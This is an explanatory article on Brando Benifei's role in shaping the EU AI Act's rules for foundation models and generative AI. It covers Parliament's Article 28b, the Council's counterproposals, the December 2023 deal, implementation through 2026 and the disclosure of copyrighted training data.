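# Brando Benifei on regulating foundation models and generative AI in the EU AI Act

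## How did ChatGPT bring foundation models into the AI Act?

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. A few uses are illegal, others count as high-risk and bring strict duties, and the rest face light transparency rules or none. The Act also places duties on companies that develop large, general models like those behind ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. The Commission's proposal did not include these duties. A small group of members of the European Parliament, led by Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, wrote Parliament's version of them in the spring of 2023.

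Benifei, born in La Spezia in 1986, belongs to Italy's Democratic Party and has sat in Parliament with the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) since 2014. He spent his first term on the employment committee, then moved to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, where he was assigned the AI Act. *Artificial intelligence act*, an early briefing, provisionally lists that committee as the only one in charge of the file and Benifei as the only rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position on a law and negotiates for it. Parliament later divided the lead between Benifei's committee and the civil liberties committee, whose rapporteur was Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. The two made most of their proposals on foundation models jointly, so it is hard to isolate Benifei's own contribution.

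An EU law like the AI Act starts with a Commission proposal. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then amend it on an equal footing. In Parliament, the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate with the rapporteur. The committees vote on the result, and then the full Parliament does. That final vote sets Parliament's negotiating mandate but does not make the text law. Parliament adopted its mandate for the AI Act in June 2023. The Council settles its own position, called a general approach, and the three institutions negotiate a common text in closed talks known as trilogues. Parliament and the Council must both approve the outcome. Parliament gave the AI Act its final approval on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions (Euronews, 2024).

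### An Act built around uses

The European Commission wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The *Explanatory Memorandum* accompanying its 2021 proposal stated the aim of intervening only in "concrete situations where there is a justified cause for concern". Software built to screen job applicants would be high-risk because of that intended purpose. Most other systems would carry very limited transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, Coulter and Mukherjee's Reuters account of the later drafting, reports that the 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once. The proposal's passages on AI-generated content mostly concerned deepfakes, fabricated images or recordings of real people.

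Such a scheme depends on an AI system having a specific purpose, which a foundation model lacks. In 2023, Parliament used the term for a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs push to bring chatbots like ChatGPT in line with EU's fundamental*, similarly explained that these models serve a wide and changing set of tasks instead of one fixed purpose. One customer may use the model to write poems and another to rank job applicants. If the Act regulated only uses, the model's developer would have very few obligations, and nearly all of them would fall on the firm that turned the model into a hiring tool, which would even have to give assurances about the quality of training data it had never seen.

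The national governments took up this problem before Parliament did. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that their officials discussed a French draft on 17 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. The draft defined general-purpose AI systems and set requirements for them. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) also included such systems, and the governments' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 18 November 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It covered systems whose providers (the companies that develop them and put them on the market) intend them for generally applicable functions, such as question answering and the generation of audio and video. Its definition of AI included the phrase "generative AI systems".

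If such a system might be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, its provider would have to meet high-risk requirements. Because such a system had no intended purpose, the drafters wrote that "intended purpose" in these articles would mean any possible high-risk use.

The Council's text softened these requirements in two ways. They would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act, a secondary rule over which the governments kept a say. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to do this. A provider could also avoid the requirements by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it would not hold if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers might misuse the system.

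Parliament had nothing comparable at this stage. Benifei and Tudorache released their first draft report in April 2022, and Open Future, a digital-policy think tank, noted that it contained no amendments on general-purpose AI. The committees debated the report on 11 May, six days before the governments' officials took up the French text. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* focused on a longer list of high-risk systems and a broad definition of AI.

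### From February to June 2023

In February 2023, more than two months after ChatGPT's public release, Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. He called it another discussion and did not expect the Act to deal with it. He was more worried about surveillance, saying, "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator." Coulter and Mukherjee describe members of Parliament in general as unconvinced at that point, but Tudorache's remark is not evidence of what Benifei thought. At the end of the month, the two rapporteurs circulated a new batch of compromise texts. The topics listed in *Co-rapporteurs circulate latest AI Act compromises* (2023), a notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, are prohibited practices, high-risk obligations, supervised testing schemes and the enforcement office, and do not include general-purpose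 AI.

Two weeks later, on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, the rapporteurs presented a draft on general-purpose AI. *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) describes its contents, drawing on Euractiv's reporting. The draft defined general-purpose AI in almost the same words that Parliament later used for foundation models. Providers would need external audits of a system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how far people can explain its behaviour). They would also have to find and reduce bias in their training data and document the risks they could not mitigate. A company that distributed or deployed such a system and substantially modified it would take on the duties of a high-risk provider. Meyer presumed that this would apply to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner.

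The duty to document unmitigated risks is a significant change from the 2021 proposal. It makes most sense for a product whose maker cannot control how it is later used, because firms that build on the model need to know which risks remain.

The committees postponed their vote, planned for 26 April, because systems such as ChatGPT had made members reconsider, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. On 17 April the two rapporteurs proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. The same day Tudorache, Benifei and Voss (2023) and other negotiators published an open letter on very powerful AI. The political groups reached a deal on 27 April.

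Coulter and Mukherjee, who interviewed four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks, write that a small group "hammered out" the legislation in 11 days. That is fair for the copyright rule and the final wording, but the rest took longer. The March draft was already six weeks old, and Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the stricter duties for foundation models, by then a sub-category of general-purpose AI, as earlier proposals that members confirmed. Euractiv reported only one significant last-minute change in this area, a requirement that developers design generative models in accordance with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression.

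Tudorache said he was "positively surprised" at how easily the groups had converged on foundation models. They bargained harder over other issues. The conservative European People's Party (EPP), for instance, accepted wider limits on biometric identification in exchange for dropping a proposed ban on AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications.

The negotiators agreed easily, partly because they had set aside the more drastic ideas. Mangin reports in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* that some members would have preferred a separate law on general-purpose AI. Others wanted the Act itself to go further. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal and shadow rapporteur, told Reuters that people inside and outside Parliament had called for a ban, or for classing ChatGPT as high-risk. She defended the compromise as "innovation-friendly"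 because it did neither and instead set requirements for transparency and quality.

Hahn had a point about the burden. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, an entry in an EU database and a CE mark, which shows that a product complies with EU rules. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso add that the process starts again with each update, which would be a heavy burden for a company that revises its models every few months. The high-risk label would also have fitted poorly in an Act organised by use, because it would have applied the same rules to a request for a recipe as to a hiring decision. Still, the negotiators agreed to more than "transparency and quality". Providers of foundation models would have to assess and mitigate risks and register in the EU database, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote. They could also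 be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

That last figure comes from Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament political*, published on the eve of the vote. "We can be proud of what we have done in just a few months," Benifei said in the article. He asked for a strong plenary majority to give Parliament a clear mandate for the trilogues, and he expected few changes to the text. The remaining dispute was over biometric identification, where the EPP opposed a ban and the committees were to vote separately.

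The committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, after members had tabled more than 3,000 amendments to the proposal. In statements Parliament published afterwards, Benifei talked about citizens' trust, legal certainty for businesses and a law that "must resist the challenge of time". Tudorache put more emphasis on room for start-ups and on democratic oversight. Neither mentioned foundation models. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's official summary of the vote, the full Parliament adopted the text on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and sent the file back to the committees to negotiate with the Council.

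### How much ChatGPT explains

The usual account, that ChatGPT surprised the EU's legislators and they hurriedly wrote rules for it, is mostly right for Parliament but wrong for the Act as a whole. Parliament's rapporteurs had proposed nothing on general-purpose AI in April 2022, and Tudorache ruled out detailed treatment of generative AI in February 2023, but by mid-March there was a draft. The EU governments, however, had agreed their own articles on general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's public release.

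People outside the institutions were also arguing about the question by then. In a statement on the Council's text dated 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release, the European employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) objected that broad regulation of general-purpose systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". On the other side, a group of researchers including Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak published a policy brief in April 2023 with more than 50 signatories. One of them, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, told Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, that discussions about the brief had begun before ChatGPT's launch.

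The employers and the researchers both started from the fact that a general model has no specific use of its own. The employers concluded that it fell outside a law about uses, while the researchers concluded that such a law was not enough. The researchers argued that a firm building an application may know nothing about the model's training data or design, so it cannot fix harms that begin there, and the original developer can profit while avoiding responsibility. They thought well of the Council's definition and warned against limiting the rules to chatbots. But they also warned against letting developers avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, and the exemption in the Council's text came close to allowing that, despite its good-faith conditions.

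The timing is another reason to doubt that ChatGPT's release alone caused the change in March, since the chatbot was already a sensation when Tudorache made his remark in February. Coulter and Mukherjee point to its runaway growth and to calls for regulation from Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, and others. The Council's text probably mattered too, although none of the negotiators they quote gives it as a motive. Its articles on general-purpose AI would be negotiated in the trilogues whatever Parliament did, and without a position of its own Parliament would have had to bargain over the governments' wording.

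ChatGPT most likely changed the kind of rule that Parliament chose. The Council's presidency compared the two institutions' positions for the trilogues in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). It judged that Parliament and the Council seemed to share the same concerns but had aimed at different parts of the supply chain. The Council had regulated general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, and had left the Commission to adjust the requirements later. Parliament's Article 28b regulated the foundation model itself, before anyone had built it into a product, and set out the developer's duties in the law. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have had a rule on general-purpose AI, but a weaker one, with its substance left to the Commission and an exemption for any provider that could credibly disclaim high-risk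 uses.

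## What would Article 28b have required, and how much of it became law?

Article 28b would have required any company to meet a set of duties before putting a foundation model on the EU market, whatever the model was for. The text, published in the EU's Official Journal seven months after the vote (European Parliament, 2024), covers models sold on their own, built into a product or offered as an online service. It also covers free and open-source foundation models, which Parliament explicitly denied the exemption it gave most other open-source AI components.

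Parliament's text excludes models trained for a narrow set of applications, because people can interpret and predict them more easily. The exclusion is in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. The same recital states that the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems".

### The duties in detail

Paragraph 2 contains seven duties. Under point (a), a provider had to show that it had identified, reduced and mitigated the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to document the risks it could not mitigate. Point (b) allowed providers to use only datasets under suitable governance, which meant checking whether the sources were appropriate and looking for bias.

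Point (c) would have required the provider to achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life. A model is interpretable to the extent that people can work out why it produces a given output. Corrigibility, a term from AI safety research, means that people can correct, retrain or shut down a system without the system working against them. Article 28b defines neither term. In 2023 no developer could explain in detail why a large language model gave a particular answer, so how demanding this duty was would have depended on what regulators accepted as appropriate.

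The other four duties were more conventional. Point (d) required providers to follow standards for reducing energy use and waste, once they existed, and to make the model's consumption measurable. Point (e) required technical documentation and clear instructions, so that firms building on the model could meet their own obligations. Points (f) and (g) required a quality management system and an entry in the EU database. Providers also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after release.

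Paragraph 4 added three duties for providers of generative AI and for any firm that specialised a foundation model into a generative system. Both had to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, build in adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law, and publish a summary of their copyrighted training data. Benifei expected the trilogues to strengthen the labelling rule. He told the plenary on 13 June that the Act in effect already provided for watermarking, a technique for making AI-generated content identifiable, but that the negotiators would probably spell this out more clearly (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023).

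The rapporteurs' draft of March 2023 would have required external audits. The article Parliament adopted was softer and mentions independent experts only as an example of a suitable method. According to a recital, expertise in assessing these models was lacking and methods for third-party audits were still under development.

The maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever was higher, was also fairly low by the Act's standards. The maximum was €20 million or 4% for breaking the data and transparency rules for high-risk systems, and €40 million or 7% for using AI in a way the Act banned.

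### A recruitment firm as an example

Suppose a developer sells online access to a large language model, and a recruitment firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Under Article 28b, the developer would have had to check its training data for bias, treat discrimination as a foreseeable risk, test the model and document any risks it could not fix, all before releasing the model. It would not have had to assess the model as a hiring tool, because the recruitment firm built that tool.

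The recruitment firm would have become the provider of a high-risk system and had to complete its own testing, documentation and conformity assessment. The developer would have had to give it technical documentation and reasonable help, including technical access. Because the developer sells access to the model but keeps the model itself, a recital would have extended this cooperation for as long as the service ran. The developer could have ended it early by handing over the model with extensive information about the data, or by restricting the service so that the firm could comply without its help. Article 28a would have protected small firms and start-ups from unfair contract terms imposed by suppliers, such as a clause excluding the supplier's liability for gross negligence.

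If the tool then ranked women lower than equally qualified men, an authority could examine both companies to find out whether the developer had skipped the bias checks or the recruitment firm had ignored a documented weakness. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the authority could have required little of the developer.

### What developers disclosed in 2023

The day after Parliament's vote, a Stanford University team published the first systematic comparison of the text with industry practice. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) extracted 22 requirements and kept the 12 they could check from public information. These included three on data, two on computing resources, four on the model and three on its deployment. The team scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors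 first scored every provider independently, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The whole team then settled the final scores.

No provider came close to full marks. Tech Brew (2023) reported scores of 36 for BLOOM, the open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha scored less than a quarter of the maximum. Many providers did badly on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation and testing, and none of the ten explained which risks it could not mitigate and why. "We cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are," Klyman said in Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

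Providers of open models did well on disclosure. EleutherAI, for example, scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing resources. Providers of closed models did well on deployment, where PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12, partly because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can see and control how customers use it.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible, noting that the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement would add up to 42. That total is weaker evidence than it looks, because it combines an open provider's disclosure with a closed provider's control over deployment, and they describe how hard it is to have both. Their case is stronger for the documentation duties, which cost little compared with building a model. They acknowledged leaving out some of the most substantive requirements, which outsiders could not check, so full compliance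 would have been harder than the scores imply. The results describe only June 2023, and the team has since added a note that company practices have changed considerably.

### Binding rules or codes of conduct

The industry made its main objection before the vote. In the spring of 2023 DOT Europe, a trade association whose members included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, argued that "not all GPAI [general-purpose AI] is high risk". It feared that lawmakers would regulate a whole technology because of a few prominent chatbots. It wanted existing laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, to handle problems specific to one field.

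Parliament met part of this objection. It did not class foundation models as high-risk, and it separated them from the wider group of general-purpose systems, as DOT Europe had asked. But Article 28b imposed the same seven duties on the provider of every foundation model, whether hundreds of millions of people used the model or a start-up had released it for free. The provider of a small model could argue about what was "appropriate", but it would still have to assess risks, set up a quality management system and register the model.

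Benifei was more concerned that voluntary commitments would displace the law. In the June debate he supported two such schemes: the AI Pact, through which companies would prepare for the Act before it applied, and a code of conduct for generative AI. But he said nobody should think of them as a substitute for the binding rules, and that Parliament would not let large companies or governments dilute its work. Tudorache agreed, saying in the same debate that hoping for companies to regulate themselves was "not enough to safeguard our citizens".

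The voluntary schemes were meant to cover the period before the Act applied, which Breton had just reminded members would not be until 2026. As of 21 June, according to Mangin in *AI Act, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue of its early partial*, Benifei planned to press at the next trilogue, on 18 July, for part of the Act to apply early, possibly only to certain systems such as generative AI. He worried that the two schemes might have a "problematic impact" on the legislators' work.

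The governments' challenge began on 7 November, when the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed that the Commission alone should supervise foundation models, with adversarial evaluations for "high-impact" ones, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). In an adversarial evaluation, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Eleven days later Italy, France and Germany, three of the largest member states, circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

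The only mandatory element was a model card, a short document on what a model can do and where it fails. It might also give the number of parameters, the intended use, studies of bias and the results of security tests. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them later, after an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the breaches. The three governments also opposed two tiers of foundation models. They argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself", and that the EU should not write untested norms into law.

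Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* calls this a U-turn, which is only partly fair. The Council's 2022 position had also regulated general-purpose systems but not the underlying models, and the three governments still accepted rules for such systems. They departed more from the Spanish presidency's compromise than from their own earlier vote.

Benifei had commented on the deadlock on 15 November, three days before the paper circulated. He said that leaving the rules to a future AI body and to implementing acts might unblock the talks, "but delegating is not the desired scenario". He was under pressure to compromise. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights* reports that he told an IAPP congress the same day that Parliament wanted an agreement and felt the urgency.

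The three governments had a good case against point (c). A legal duty to reach an appropriate level of corrigibility, backed by fines, is hard to defend when nobody has agreed how to measure corrigibility. Parliament admitted in a recital that methods for auditing these models were immature. Article 28b also relied on future standards to define its general terms precisely, so standards bodies would still have decided some of what Benifei did not want to delegate.

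Benifei had the better argument on documentation and risk assessment. As researchers had argued in their brief of April 2023, some harms begin with the developer, and the firm that builds the application cannot address them. The Stanford results also gave little reason to rely on voluntary disclosure. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it was withholding the model's size, training method and dataset construction, citing competition as well as safety. The governments based their model cards on what developers already published, and their plan had no immediate penalty for a company that published less.

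### The deal of December 2023

The final trilogue ran from 6 December to late on 8 December. The negotiators settled the rules for models in the first 22 hours, and Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, described two tiers: every general-purpose AI model would face transparency rules, and powerful models whose effects could be systemic would face stricter ones. The three governments got codes as a way to show compliance with legal duties, not as a replacement for them.

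The law presumes that a model is in the upper tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the provisional deal, reports that negotiators had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier, for instance because of its capabilities or its number of business users. The analysis warns that a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time, because smaller models trained on more and better data can outperform larger ones. The Commission can change the threshold for this reason.

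Agence Europe is right about the form of the rules, which are binding and apply to the model itself, but much less of Article 28b's content became law. The table compares Article 28b with the Act as adopted (the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) and with the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*. "Most capable models" are those that Article 51 classes as posing systemic risk.

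| Duty in Article 28b | Counterpart in the final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks | Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | Narrowed to the most capable models |
| Use only datasets checked for suitability and bias | Describe data sources and bias checks in the technical documentation (Article 53) | Duty to check dropped; documentation kept |
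| Reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility and safety | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing (Article 55) | Required levels dropped; testing narrowed to the most capable models |
| Ensure cybersecurity | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55) | Narrowed to the most capable models |
| Reduce energy use and make it measurable | State energy consumption in the technical documentation (Article 53) | Duty to reduce dropped; documentation kept |
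| Give documentation to firms building on the model | Same duty (Article 53) | Kept, with an open-source exemption |
| Run a quality management system | None | Dropped |
| Register the model in the EU database | None, though providers must notify the Commission of models that meet the systemic-risk criteria (Article 52) | Dropped |
| Keep documentation for ten years | Same period, for the EU representatives of non-EU providers (Article 54) | Kept in part |
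| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Same duty, plus machine-readable marking of generated content (Article 50) | Kept and extended, as a duty on AI systems |
| Build safeguards against illegal content | None for models in general | Dropped |
| Summarise copyrighted training data | Summarise all training content (Article 53) | Kept and widened |

The change matters most for models below the threshold. Parliament's text would have required their providers to look for risks and reduce them, while the final Act mainly requires them to document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. Open-source providers below the threshold are exempt from the technical documentation but still need the copyright policy and the summary. This addresses the industry's complaint about uniform duties, but the provider of a biased model of moderate size can now comply with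 Article 53 as long as it describes the model properly.

The negotiators also added duties that were not in Article 28b. Providers of the most capable models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The maximum fine rose to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. After the deal, Benifei credited "the resilience of the European Parliament" in Agence Europe and said that implementation would be essential.

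### The law since August 2025

The duties on general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 53*. Models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Parliament and Council set 2 August 2026 as the general start date for the rest of the Act, so model providers came under the rules a year earlier than most other companies. This early start is close to what Benifei had asked for in June 2023, although other negotiators may have wanted it too.

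For the first year, the Commission could not fine a provider for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the 2025 Code of Practice, whose list of risks caused a separate dispute, or by showing the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

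Parliament and the Council have amended the Act once since its adoption, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission's consolidated version of Article 53 shows no changes from the Omnibus, so the basic duties on model providers remain the same. However, the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, such as OpenAI's chatbot.

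The Omnibus also restored a small part of what the negotiators had dropped in 2023. It bans AI systems intended to create sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Article 28b would have required the model's developer to provide safeguards against every kind of illegal content.

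The most important change for the recruitment firm is the Omnibus's delay of the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, reported in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The developer must already supply documentation to help the firm meet its high-risk duties, but the firm does not have to meet them until 2027 at the earliest.

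## What did Benifei want developers to disclose about copyrighted training data?

On 17 April 2023, ten days before the political groups reached their deal, Benifei and Tudorache proposed that companies with generative AI systems disclose any copyrighted material, such as books, photographs or videos, that they had used for training. Coulter and Mukherjee learned this from four people who had attended the meetings and asked not to be named. The proposal won cross-party support.

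Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, wanted to go further and require companies to ask rightsholders for permission before using their works. The negotiators rejected this as too restrictive and a possible threat to a young industry. Benifei's proposal let companies train on whatever copyright law already allowed, as long as they told the public what they had used.

### Why the opt-out depends on disclosure

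Developers could already rely on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. They need lawful access to the works, but they do not have to ask permission or pay. Rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, which for works on the web usually means a machine-readable notice. After that, a company needs a licence. Voss's proposal would have reversed this default for AI training.

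The opt-out is hard to enforce because only the developer knows what it copied. Suppose a publisher posts a novel on its website with an opt-out notice, and a developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages, ignores the notice or finds the novel on a pirate site. The publisher cannot easily show that the developer copied the novel, because it sees only the finished model, which may never reproduce a sentence of the book. The Federation of European Publishers' *Book publishers welcome the adoption of the AI Act* made this complaint on the day of Parliament's vote in June 2023, calling generative AI a "black-box" even for rightsholders who had opted out.

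A lack of such evidence became an issue in a later case in Hungary, where Like Company, a press publisher, brought a claim against Google over its Gemini chatbot. The Hungarian court put questions about AI training to the EU's Court of Justice. In November 2026 the Court's adviser on the case, Szpunar (2026), concluded in the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that these questions were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. A public record of Google's sources might have shown whether it had.

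### What Parliament's clause left open

By June 2023 the rapporteurs' proposal had become Article 28b(4)(c), under which the European Parliament wanted providers of generative AI to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". This was weaker than the version Reuters had described in April, under which providers would disclose any copyrighted material. Parliament did not explain how much detail was sufficient. A provider could have argued that one paragraph about "books and news articles from the open web" was enough, while a publisher could have argued for a list of titles. It was also unclear whether a summary "of the use" of data had to name the sources or only explain what the provider had done with them.

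The clause also depended on developers being able to separate protected data from the rest. In the EU, copyright arises without registration, so there is no complete register to check. A single web page may combine a journalist's article, an agency's photograph and readers' comments, each with a different owner. Other texts are free to use because the author died long ago or chose an open licence, but the page may not show this. A developer that wrongly classed data as unprotected could have left it out of the summary, and nobody outside the company could have noticed.

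Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a similar argument in Techdirt in June 2026 about a Californian bill that would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works in their training data. He called this practically impossible, because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works and copyright information on the open web is often missing or wrong. He expected the burden to favour the largest AI companies. This is a strong objection to listing individual works but a weaker one to Parliament's clause, since a company can summarise its sources without determining the copyright status of every page.

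Rightsholders welcomed the clause but thought it did too little. The publishers' federation said that a "detailed summary" would not let its members protect their rights. It wanted access to a detailed list of the books and articles used and where the developer had collected them. Screenwriters and directors had a more basic objection. The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Statement* (2023) argued that the EU had not designed its mining exceptions for generative AI, that opting out was unworkable and that authors received nothing when a company relied on the exception. Better disclosure could meet most of the publishers' demand, but it would not get screenwriters paid for work that developers had copied lawfully.

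### From copyrighted data to all training content

The final Act removed the need to sort protected from unprotected data. Under Article 53(1)(d), providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of all the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office. This wider duty makes it harder for a company to leave out a source by claiming that copyright does not cover it.

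However, the negotiators limited the detail required. According to a presentation by the AI Office (2025), the accompanying recital calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope "rather than technically detailed". The summary should help rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest to enforce their rights, while taking account of providers' trade secrets.

Unlike Article 28b, Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for using state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect opt-outs. Providers that sign the Code of Practice's copyright chapter commit, for example, to follow robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell crawlers what not to access. The summary gives outsiders some means of checking whether a company followed its policy when collecting data.

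The AI Office consulted on the template in the summer of 2024 and received more than 430 responses, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. The template has three parts: general information, a list of data sources and an account of how the provider processed the data.

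| Field | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| General information | The provider, the model, the types of data, their approximate size in broad ranges and the date of the latest data |
| Public datasets | The names of large datasets and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the provider has such licences, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | The names of datasets that are publicly known and a general description of the others |
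| Data scraped from the web | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of sites and a list of the main domains |
| User data | Whether the provider used data from its users, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Whether the provider trained on AI-generated data, and which models produced it |
| Other sources | A description of anything not covered above |
| Opt-outs | The measures taken to respect them |
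| Illegal content | The measures taken to keep it out of the training data |

The list of domains is the most useful field for many rightsholders. It must cover the top 10% of the domains that the provider scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A small or medium-sized company can list only the top 5%, or 1,000 domains.

If a regional newspaper that opted out in January 2025 finds its website on the list, it learns that the provider scraped the site and can look for the named crawlers in its server records. If the provider collected all its web data after January 2025, the newspaper has good grounds for a complaint. If the collection ran from 2023 to 2026, the summary does not show whether the crawler came before or after the opt-out. It also does not show which articles the provider took or whether they remained in the data after filtering. If the site is among the other 90% of domains,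 it will not be on the list. The newspaper can ask the provider, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer such questions.

How much a novelist can learn from the summary may depend on how the provider obtained the book. If it was in a large public dataset, the summary names the dataset, and the novelist may be able to search it. If the provider bought it from a data broker, the summary may describe the purchase only in general terms.

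The Commission protected confidentiality most in the fields on private data. For licensed works, this does little harm to rightsholders, because those who signed a licence already know about it. The vague description of other private datasets is a more serious gap, because an author cannot otherwise find out what a broker sold.

The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", so providers can publish more. They have a commercial reason not to, because a competitor could learn something from a company's choice and mix of sources. OpenAI cited competition when it withheld details of GPT-4's dataset. But competition is a weaker reason to withhold a list of websites that any company can crawl.

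It is too early to judge the summaries by their results, because enforcement began only in August 2026. Even a complete summary gives the newspaper in the example only a domain name and a range of dates, so its value will depend on whether courts and the AI Office accept such evidence as a reason to demand more information.

### Benifei's demands since 2025

Before the template appeared, Benifei was dissatisfied with how the Commission was applying the transparency rules. On 17 February 2025 he briefed Parliament's internal market committee on the second draft of the Code of Practice. According to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*, he said "serious concerns" remained about the transparency of training data and its accessibility for "downstream suppliers", the firms that build on a model, so his concern went beyond copyright.

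He was also unhappy with the third draft. On 29 April 2025, the day after a committee debate in the European Parliament, Isabelle Szczepanski of the news site Électron Libre reported that Benifei feared the Commission was making developers' obligations lighter than those in the Act. He asked for a substantial revision before publication. The draft covered fundamental rights, transparency and copyright, and he criticised the Code as a whole.

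Benifei's most specific demands on copyright date from September 2025. Voss had drafted a report asking the Commission for new rules on copyright and generative AI, and the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) collects the 370 amendments that members tabled to it. Benifei co-signed dozens of them with other Socialists and Democrats. Tiemo Wölken, a German member, is listed as the first signatory, so Benifei supported these amendments but may not have written them.

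In one of the amendments, Benifei and nine colleagues wanted the AI Office to require more detailed information in the template, so that rightsholders could properly assess possible infringements. They accepted that companies have trade secrets to protect but did not want them to use this as an excuse to avoid legitimate disclosure. Laurence Farreng, a French liberal, and three colleagues also criticised the template, writing that it did not guarantee adequate transparency. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish conservative, instead wanted to delete the report's call for full disclosure.

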